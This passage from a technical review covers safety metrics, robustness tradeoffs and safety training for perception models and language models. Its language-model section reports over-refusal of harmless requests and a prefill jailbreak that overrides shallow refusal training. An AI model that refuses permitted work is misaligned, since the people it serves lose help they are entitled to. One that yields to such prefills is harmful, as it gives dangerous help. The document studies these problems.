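Suppose that a scene contains one car on a collision course, with a criticality of 0.9, and nine harmless cars at 0.1 each. A detector that misses only the dangerous car has an ordinary recall of 90% but a safety-weighted recall of 50%, which better reflects how serious the miss is. However, the numerator of safety-weighted recall uses the detector's own estimates of criticality, so errors in those estimates can inflate it. If the detector wrongly places the nine harmless cars closer, so that each appears to have a criticality of 0.2, the safety-weighted recall rises to 100% with the dangerous car still missing. An engineer who looks only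 at recall would miss this problem, which shows up as a fall in precision to 50%.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The new ranking differed from the ranking by average precision for 567 combinations when a detection had to be within half a metre of the true position, and for 1,425 when it only had to be within four metres. The leader on average precision often lost first place, but the top detectors were nearly tied. In one comparison, the leader scored 0.889 against 0.886 on average precision and 0.926 against 0.929 on the weighted score, and retraining either detector might well reverse that result. A team free to choose among 1,500 settings can also find one that favours its own detector, so it should derive the limits from braking distances and speeds before it sees any results.

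Another kind of measure looks at how detection errors change the car's plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) trains a planner on recorded driving to predict where the car will go next. It then runs the planner twice, once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the detected ones $\hat o$, and adds up the difference between the two predictions over the next few moments:

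$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\,|\,o^*)\,\big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\,|\,\hat o)\Big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position a time $\Delta$ from now, and KL is the divergence that TRADES also uses. Because PKL depends on how a perception error changes the plan, nobody has to decide in advance which objects are dangerous. If missing a parked car leaves the plan unchanged, PKL is zero. If the planner would brake with probability 0.9 when a pedestrian is detected and 0.1 when the pedestrian is missed, the divergence for that choice is 1.76.

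*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that PKL agrees with mean average precision over a whole dataset but differs from it in dense traffic, at intersections, at high speed, in rain and at night. For one detector, mean average precision was 0.49 when the car was standing still and 0.51 when it was barely moving, while PKL rose from 0.13 to 1.35, because an error matters much more once the car has a path to change.

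One objection to PKL is that it depends on the planner. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compares PKL with the criticality-weighted measures on nuScenes scenes, some altered by deleting real detections or adding false ones near the car. Both kinds of measure generally got worse as errors increased. In one scene, though, deleting the detection of the nearest car improved a detector's PKL from 3.67 to 3.31, because the planner happened to choose a path closer to the correct one. In the same scene, adding one false car raised another detector's PKL from 0.68 to 20.74.

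The two kinds of measure agreed only weakly. Their rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.32 on unaltered scenes and reached 0.60 only in scenes with deleted detections and at most four cars. PKL also gives a single number for both misses and false alarms, so it cannot show which a detector is prone to. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both measures. Two of the three researchers invented one of the measures, but the recommendation seems fair because each measure reflects errors that the other does not.

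Other proposals combine more considerations into one score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* starts from general detection quality and multiplies it by a factor for each missed object that could be in a collision: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. The zero is a sensible choice because good detection elsewhere then cannot offset a probable death. The values in between divide the range and do not come from accident data. *EPSM* scores the detection of objects and lanes together, and states in its conclusion that such a score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. None of these measures supplies a threshold, so a team still has to derive one from the hazards. Whether a better score goes with fewer collisions is a separate question.

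### When misses and false alarms are both dangerous

Several candidate models may meet every requirement. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting each model's misses against its false alarms and choosing one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate has fewer of one without having more of the other. For example, three candidates might perform as follows.

| Candidate | Frames with a sign in which it misses the sign | Sign-free frames with a false report |
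|---|---|---|
| K | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| L | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| M | 3.5% | 0.6% |

L is better than M on both counts, which rules out M. Choosing between K and L requires a judgement about harm, and the percentages are a poor basis for it because frames with a stop sign are rarer than frames without one. Suppose that in 1,000 miles the car passes 50 stop signs, each in view for 60 frames, and records 900,000 other frames. K then misses signs in 144 frames and makes false reports in 1,800, while L misses signs in 90 frames and makes false reports in 4,500. L has 54 fewer missed frames but 2,700 more false ones, so it is the better choice only if a missed frame does at least 50 times as much harm as a false one.

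An error in a single frame rarely causes harm, however, so it would be better to run each candidate's output through the decision software and count the junctions where the car fails to stop and the places where it stops unnecessarily. A candidate with scattered false reports might cause no unnecessary stops, while one with fewer false reports might cause a stop because they are concentrated on a single billboard.

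Ceccarelli and Montecchi instead treat misses as a matter of safety and false alarms as a matter of reliability, meaning uninterrupted service. An engineer can then set the safety-weighted recall a car needs and pick the detector with the best precision at that level. They add that a detector with good precision and poor recall might be safe on a quiet motorway but not in a city. This division does not fit an emergency brake like SMIRK's, where a false alarm can kill, so both error rates need their own limits and precision cannot serve as a tie-breaker between models that are otherwise safe.

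### What standards and law ask for

Under current standards, engineers mostly have to derive and justify criteria and set the numbers themselves. For cars, the main document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. It extends the older ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough. It gives guidance on deriving safety requirements for machine learning, designing metrics and thresholds, and combining numerical targets with qualitative arguments. But its introduction says that detailed requirements are not possible, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Each project needs its own argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope and stays with the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

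ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. ISO has begun work on a full series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms. It was still a preliminary item in March 2026, and ISO has since registered it as a new project.

The cross-industry reference is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. Part 1 covers methods, techniques and architectures, and is for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN, the German standards institute. Part 3,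 *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to record which loss function they chose and how it relates to the performance metrics, and to set acceptable levels of robustness and stability. An applicant whose component was trained to minimize average error but judged on near-collisions would therefore have to explain how the two are related.

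Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, protect the system against adversarial examples. The article gives no thresholds and does not mention loss functions. It does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own sectors' approval rules, but lawmakers must take the article's requirements into account when they revise those rules.

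Some experts want numerical performance criteria. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state media report from September, describes the start of work on an international standard for AI safety in cars, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. In it, Li Bo, a senior researcher at the Chinese institute for automotive standards, says that automated driving may fail at most once in 10,000 hours of operation, and that engineers must divide this allowance among the AI subsystems and the situations they face. Demonstrating the overall rate at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 hours without a failure. If ten subsystems shared the allowance equally, and any one of them could cause a failure alone, each would need about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years of continuous driving. Retraining a subsystem would restart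 its count unless the team could show that the old evidence still applied to the new model.

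## What safety and robustness training costs in ordinary performance

When a component has several limits to meet, training it towards one can make another harder to meet. When Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, for instance, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by about eight percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether such losses are avoidable. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that they are, but accept that the answer matters in practice. A self-driving car encounters ordinary street signs far more often than altered ones, so a designer who had to choose between accuracy and robustness might well choose accuracy.

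### A task where the two goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong clue and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

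Each weak clue is the label times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of one weak clue matches the label only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average's expected value is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

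Suppose an attacker can change every clue by up to $2\eta=0.06$. The strong clue stays close to +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only its sign keeps its 95% accuracy. But the attacker can move the mean of every weak clue from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and a classifier that averages the weak clues is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

A cleverer combination of the clues doesn't help. Take any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy:

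1. In 5% of examples the strong clue is wrong. The classifier makes errors on at most 1% of all examples, so it gets at least four fifths of this group right, by trusting the weak clues over the strong one.
2. In the other 95%, the attacker reverses the weak clues. The classifier sees the same kind of disagreement, trusts the weak clues at least four fifths of the time, and is wrong.
3. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all examples.

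On one artificial task, any classifier with an ordinary error rate of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$, however much data it learns from. A classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of up to 95%, but one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves something similar for another artificial task, where adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data.

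Adversarial training may reduce ordinary accuracy only when there is enough training data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small samples of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy because the altered images served as extra data. As the samples grew, this advantage disappeared, and adversarial training eventually lowered ordinary accuracy.

### How far apart real classes are

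Yang and colleagues reply that real images differ from this task. They measured how close images of different classes come to each other in datasets including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses some of ImageNet's classes. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value.

| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual size of attack |
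|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can assign each image to the class with the nearest member. An image moved by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the size of the attack. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for these images, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem is in the training methods.

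The distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because two photographs count as far apart if they differ widely in a single pixel value, and unrelated photographs nearly always do. A sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier is both accurate and robust on that task. Among 50,000 of its examples, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some clue, over 60 times the size of the attack. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than whole distributions, but they expect near-overlaps to be too rare to affect test scores.

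There is also evidence that some real classes overlap at the usual attack size of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 attacked CIFAR-10 images invalid, and in 39% of these most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network. The attack therefore seems to have changed the class of about 280 of the 10,000 test images, and a classifier that still gave the original answer for them would disagree with what people see.

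Training may be unable to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of artificial tasks, each of which has a perfectly robust classifier. A learning algorithm can reach 100% ordinary accuracy on all of the tasks, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy, about the same as guessing between two labels. This suggests that the training data lack the information needed to learn a robust classifier.

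The most recent theory supports Yang and colleagues for small perturbations. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compared the best robust decision boundary with the most accurate one, allowing classifiers of any shape. The distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ if the accurate boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. They describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as applying to linear classifiers, although it covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task is as large as the gap between the class averages, while the new bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is small.

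The finite-sample version of the new bound also requires at least about $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that is more than $10^{6{,}900}$ images.

### What comparable networks show

Papers on robust networks rarely report what the same network would score after ordinary training. Bunzel added that comparison for nearly all the robust models on RobustBench. Among networks with an ordinarily trained counterpart of exactly the same design, the robust versions scored an average of 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10, 14.0 lower on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 lower on ImageNet.

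Those averages include old networks, and the best newer ones do better. The table compares some of them with both an ordinary network of similar design and the best ordinary network on the public leaderboards Bunzel used. The CIFAR-100 network is the top entry on RobustBench, and the ImageNet network comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Test and largest change per pixel | Robust network | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Similar ordinary network | Best ordinary network |
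|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 95.2% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 80.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% | – | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap in ordinary accuracy between the robust network and a similar ordinary one shrank from 7.9 points in 2017 to 2.3 in 2024, while accuracy under attack rose by 28 points. This is good evidence that much of the original loss came from the methods and data of 2017. But the 2.3-point gap probably understates the remaining loss, because the 2024 network trained on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic, while the ordinary one had only the standard training images and might also have improved with more. Nobody has published the fairest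 comparison for the ImageNet network either. That would use an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same billion web images.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of network size more cleanly, using handwritten digits. A small network scored 97.5% on unaltered digits with the strongest setting of TRADES, which trains for accuracy and stability together, and 99.2% with ordinary training. A larger network scored 99.6% with TRADES and 99.5% without it. Increasing the network's size was enough to remove the loss of accuracy, though the task was very easy.

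Better methods also reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy on harder tasks. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) adapted two networks that recognise where a photograph was taken. Plain adversarial training lowered their ordinary accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points within three passes through the data and added little robustness. The paper's method reached 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack while losing less than five points of ordinary accuracy. Plain adversarial training eventually produced more robust networks than that, but their ordinary accuracy had by then fallen by 13 to 14 points. On ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) raised a standard network's ordinary accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points.

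If a change in training improves both ordinary accuracy and robustness, the earlier training was inefficient, but the two goals may still conflict once that inefficiency is removed. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), giving unaltered CIFAR-10 images more weight raised a small network's accuracy both on those images and on images altered by up to 8/255. For a larger and better network, the same change raised ordinary accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 48.3% to 46.6%.

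A robustness gain that appears to leave ordinary accuracy intact can also be a measurement error. MeanSparse seemed to raise the top CIFAR-100 network's accuracy under attack from 42.7% to 44.8%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A stronger attack then reduced the 44.8% to 42.3%, slightly below the network without MeanSparse.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that robustness training has another benefit to set against the lost accuracy, because robust networks rely less on faint patterns that people ignore and so process images more as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* limits that claim. In its experiment, 60 people chose between the two answers that pairs of robust ImageNet networks gave for 1,008 images generated to make them disagree. On images designed to split it from another network, each of the four networks matched people's choices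 about half the time, which is chance level. The majority view of other participants matched those choices about 86% of the time. Because the images were made to produce disagreement, such disagreements may be much rarer in ordinary photographs.

### Braking for nothing

Training a detector not to miss pedestrians usually makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose a detector gives every object a score, and that scores average 3 for pedestrians and 0 for other objects, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The detector reports any object that scores above a threshold.

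| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | Other objects reported as pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.67 | 1.0% | 25% |
| −0.09 | 0.1% | 54% |

If a car passes 200 other objects for every pedestrian, moving from the first row to the second prevents about 0.057 misses per pedestrian and adds about 37 false alarms. That is roughly 650 false alarms for each miss avoided, so the move reduces harm only if a miss is more than about 650 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio would be hard to defend for SMIRK, because its false alarms can kill.

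Training that only makes the detector report more objects has the same effect as lowering the threshold. If training instead separated pedestrians from other objects better, so that their average scores were 4 points apart rather than 3, the detector could miss 1% of pedestrians and report only 4.7% of other objects.

Feifel and colleagues' detectors found nearly every close pedestrian only at thresholds that also produced frequent false reports. In the RetinaNet tests of Lyssenko and colleagues, weighting pedestrians by distance alone raised the number of false reports per correct one from 0.28 to 0.39. Weighting them by their combined score found just as many of the pedestrians in danger, with hardly any more false reports than the ordinary loss. The increase in false reports that comes with fewer misses therefore depends on how precisely the loss picks out the dangerous cases, but each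 version found only four more pedestrians than the ordinary loss, too few to show how much.

### Refusing harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one is a language model's equivalent of ghost braking. Safety training has traditionally taught models either to comply or to refuse, so a model that becomes more cautious refuses more harmless requests as well as more dangerous ones.

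Some excessive refusal seems to come from how the training answers are written. They often contain a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", followed by a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests, with no consistent loss of safety on prompts designed to get around the training and no loss of general ability.

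OpenAI changed its approach in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse, gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance when asked in technical language, but refused when asked for the same information more bluntly. The training had taught o3 to judge the user's apparent intention, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous the answer is.

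Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving general information without usable detail, and declining with a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer with

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose that a full answer to the firework question has $h=1$ and $s=0$, a bare refusal has $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, and a general answer about licensing and safe design has $h=0.6$ and $s=1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general answer.

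Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but their reward multiplies helpfulness $h$ by safety $s$, so greater helpfulness can make up for a slight violation. An answer with $h=1$ and $s=0.8$ earns 0.8, more than a fully compliant answer with $h$ below 0.8. Only the most serious violations, which have $s=0$, earn nothing however helpful the answer is.

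To isolate the effect, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completions. For each of 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five outside reviewers judged two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
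|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, which differ in much besides safety training. The pair shows a large gain in usefulness with no overall loss of safety. Automated grading on about 9,000 prompts gave the same result. The controlled model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. It was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

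The automated helpfulness scores are less convincing. On malicious requests they rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but much of that gain follows from the scoring rules, under which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. OpenAI also designed, trained and graded the models itself. Still, *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

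Safety training can also weaken reasoning on problems unrelated to safety. *Safety Tax* (2025) took models already trained to reason at length and then trained them for safety. This restored their safety but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on direct refusals restored more safety than training on examples with reasoning, but it also lowered accuracy more. The paper calls the trade-off seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to reduce the trade-off, including shorter safety reasoning and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

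### The cost in computing

Each step of adversarial training runs an attack before updating the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with the usual ten attack steps on CIFAR-10, this takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Larger networks and data sets increase the computation further. The group's best network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train, though it only classifies images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes.

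Some of this computation is avoidable. By balancing network size against the amount of data, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about one point with the same amount of training computation and a network less than a third as large. They also estimate that halving a network from its most efficient size adds only about 10% to the training computation needed for the same result. A carmaker would probably accept that, since it trains the network once but runs it in every car. For ImageNet, researchers often cut the attack to three steps, as *Generalist++* did, which saves computation but trains the network against a weaker attack.

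Larger networks are also more robust, even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that every tenfold increase in parameters lowered the success rate of attacks using masks, overlaid objects and image corruptions by about 13 percentage points. But a network ten times larger needs roughly ten times the computing for every image, and a car has to process each image in a fraction of a second.

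### What would settle the dispute

Tsipras and colleagues point out that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may get part of their accuracy from faint patterns that an attacker can reverse, and would lose that part in robust training. Proof that such a classifier exists would therefore not change their position. It would be refuted if a robust network matched the best ordinary one on a task as hard as ImageNet, with the same design, data and computing. Robust networks have done this on digits, but that task is too easy to persuade them.

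Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to networks whose outputs change too sharply and that do much better on training images than on new ones. They would be wrong if accuracy were still lost after both faults were fixed. One of their own experiments already counts against the second explanation. On SVHN, they added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The adversarially trained network then did as well on new images as on training images, but it scored 93.1%, compared with 96.7% for an ordinary network with dropout. They could fairly answer that a larger or smoother network might close the remaining gap, so the test has to be repeated with networks so large that more capacity no longer helps, and with attacks too small to change what people see.

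*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax for reasoning models as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. To show that the tax is avoidable, researchers would have to eliminate that drop and demonstrate that the model still refuses the requests it should.

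## Whether a safer component makes a safer system

Training a safety requirement into a component is worth the lost accuracy, false alarms and extra computing only if it leads to less harm in use. It might not, because the component may meet the requirement on its training data but not on new inputs. Even if the component meets it on every input, the system around it may still crash.

### From training data to new inputs

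Many different networks usually score equally well on the same loss function. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained the same networks several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on stress tests, such as photographs with altered contrast or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

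A safety term in the loss limits which networks training can produce only where the training data include cases to which the term applies. If SMIRK's developers retrained their detector with a harm-weighted loss, two runs could produce detectors that miss equally few pedestrians in the usual test but differ considerably in how well they detect construction workers, and repeating that test would not reveal the difference.

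Constraints have the same weakness. Shrinking a network by removing parameters can hurt its accuracy more for some groups of people than for others. Hashemizadeh and colleagues, some of whom later argued for constraints alongside Ramirez, used constraints to limit how far any group could fall behind. They reported in 2024 that their networks met the limits on training data but often broke them on new data, as did networks trained with rival methods.

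Cotter and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2019, in which one set of data trains the network and a second set updates only the Lagrange multipliers. Because the second set affects the network only through a few multipliers, the network cannot easily memorise it. Violations on new data were usually smaller, though the error rate was sometimes somewhat higher. Neither this remedy nor the theory of constrained learning covers conditions that are missing from both sets.

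Safety training for language models gives the clearest example of a requirement learned in a shallow way. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p\big(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's answer. The models had learned to open with a refusal, and the rest of the answer followed from that opening. When an attacker supplied the first few words of a compliant answer instead, a chat model from Meta's Llama 2 family gave harmful help about half the time. Qi and colleagues developed two remedies for this already identified shortcut. They trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and turn into refusals, which cut the attack's success to a few per cent, and they proposed a loss that protects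 the first tokens during later fine-tuning.

### Retrained detectors in a closed loop

Testing the whole system requires a closed loop, in which the component's output steers the vehicle and the vehicle's movement determines what the component sees next. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, did this for a camera-based system that helps aircraft avoid each other. They first calculated the risk $\rho(s,\epsilon)$ of making perception error $\epsilon$ in situation $s$, taking into account how the controller would respond and what errors might follow. They then used it in two ways:

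$$\mathcal{L}_R=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\rho(s,\hat s-s),\qquad w(s)=\max_{\epsilon}\rho(s,\epsilon)-\rho(s,0)$$

The first formula adds the risk of the current error to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$, where $\hat s$ is the perceived situation. The second sets how many training images to generate for each situation. The weight $w$ is small when a collision is unavoidable even with perfect perception, and largest when there is just enough time to escape if the detector finds the other aircraft. A criticality score based on distance and time to collision would instead give the unavoidable collisions the highest weight.

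The test used 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which end in a near mid-air collision without avoiding action. Generating the training images by risk reduced near-collisions by 33%, and adding the new loss brought the reduction to 37%. The loss alone gave only "a slight increase in safety". It helped far more in a simpler task, keeping a pendulum upright from noisy camera images, where it raised the average time before failure from 234 steps to 492 out of a possible 500. This is probably because training can favour the pendulum's harmless error. Overestimating the tilt still produces a push the right way, while underestimating it may produce none. The aircraft detector either finds an intruder or misses it, so it has no harmless error for training to favour.

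The encounters were simple, with both aircraft flying straight until one took avoiding action. Corso and colleagues also assumed that false alarms do not affect the risk of collision.

Other researchers have used the system's behaviour to train the detector directly. *Enhancing System-level Safety in Autonomous Driving via Feedback Learning* (2022) scored the system against a rulebook, which lists safety rules and measures how severely the vehicle broke each one. It reported better system-level safety than with an ordinary perception model. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its collision rule adds up the square of the car's speed at every moment of contact. Other rules cover safe distance, unnecessary braking and lack of progress.

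Fine-tuning a detector on the rulebook rather than only on detection quality lowered the collision score from 42.8 to 25.1 in clear weather. In fog, which was absent from both detectors' fine-tuning, the score fell from 303.6 to 47.4. In clear weather, the rulebook detector was more accurate than the other on objects in the car's own lane (84% against 54%) but less accurate on the remaining objects (58% against 66%). Fine-tuning on a mixture of the two rewards gave a collision score of 45.7 in clear weather, slightly worse than fine-tuning on detection quality alone.

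These scores measure severity, so they can't be converted into collision counts. A single moment of contact at 6.5 metres per second would add about 42, nearly the whole clear-weather score. Fan and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs. They designed the controller so that, under stated assumptions, it breaks none of the rules when perception is perfect. In such a system nearly all harm comes from perception, so a better detector is bound to help.

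### Collisions with vehicles the car had detected

Many learned planners are nothing like that controller. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) examined the collisions of DiffusionDrive, which learns perception and planning in one network, on NeuroNCAP. This closed-loop benchmark rebuilds recorded streets as realistic images and puts another vehicle on a collision course.

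| | Collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle detected | 27.8% of runs | 65.3% |
| Other vehicle missed | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions. If better detection had prevented the remaining 4.1%, the collision rate would have fallen only from 29.0% to 27.8%.

That estimate is probably too low. Seyam and colleagues count a vehicle as detected if recall between 5 and 35 metres is at least 50%, so a collision is attributed to the planner even if it received the detection late or only intermittently. Misses also mattered more in some situations than they did overall. In frontal encounters, about 79% of runs with a missed vehicle ended in a collision, compared with 56% of those with a detected one. But even after a large correction, most of the collisions would still be attributed to the planner.

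Seyam and colleagues therefore left perception unchanged and retrained only the planner. For each planner they tested, they searched for manoeuvres by another vehicle that would make that planner crash, discarded those that no driver could have escaped, and trained it on 50 of the rest, each paired with a safe way out. Collision rates roughly halved. Training helped more when the scenes had been designed against the same planner. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on its own scenes, but by only 6.7 after training on scenes designed against another planner, SparseDrive.

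*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) used a similar approach with less consistent results. The researchers inserted vehicles on a collision course into ordinary recorded scenes, worked out how to avoid them, and trained two planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 of these scenarios. On NeuroNCAP, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD's fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. The researchers also compared the planners' paths with reference paths in 20 held-out generated scenarios, without letting the car drive the planned paths. The average distance between UniAD's planned position three seconds ahead and the reference fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0 metres, while SparseDrive's rose slightly. Anyone judging by this comparison alone would have wrongly concluded that UniAD had become better at avoiding collisions by a wider margin than SparseDrive.

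The SparseDrive figure probably overstates the planner's performance somewhat. Its closed-loop results peaked after two passes through the training data, and Theocharous and colleagues report the version from that peak, so they selected the model using the same benchmark they tested it on. The 2,000 runs per planner also cover only 20 combinations of scene and encounter, repeated with random variations.

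Very few studies have retrained a component for safety and measured the effect on the whole system. Five give usable figures.

| Study | What the researchers retrained | Test | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corso and colleagues | Aircraft detector, risk-weighted data and loss | Closed loop | 37% fewer near-collisions |
| Fan and colleagues | Object detector, rulebook reward | Closed loop | Collision score down 41% in clear weather, 84% in fog |
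| Liao and colleagues | SparseDrive, safety-weighted detection loss | Recorded scenes | 30% fewer planned collisions |
| Seyam and colleagues | Planning part of two planners | Closed loop | 56% and 49% fewer collisions |
| Theocharous and colleagues | Planning part of two planners | Closed loop | 46% and 2% fewer collisions |

Only Corso and colleagues retrained a detector and then counted near-collisions in a closed loop, and most of their gain came from the data. The percentages are not comparable across studies. Even on the same benchmark, the untrained SparseDrive had a collision rate of 28.0% in one study and 52.7% in the other. All five studies used simulation or recordings, so none measured harm on a road or in the air.

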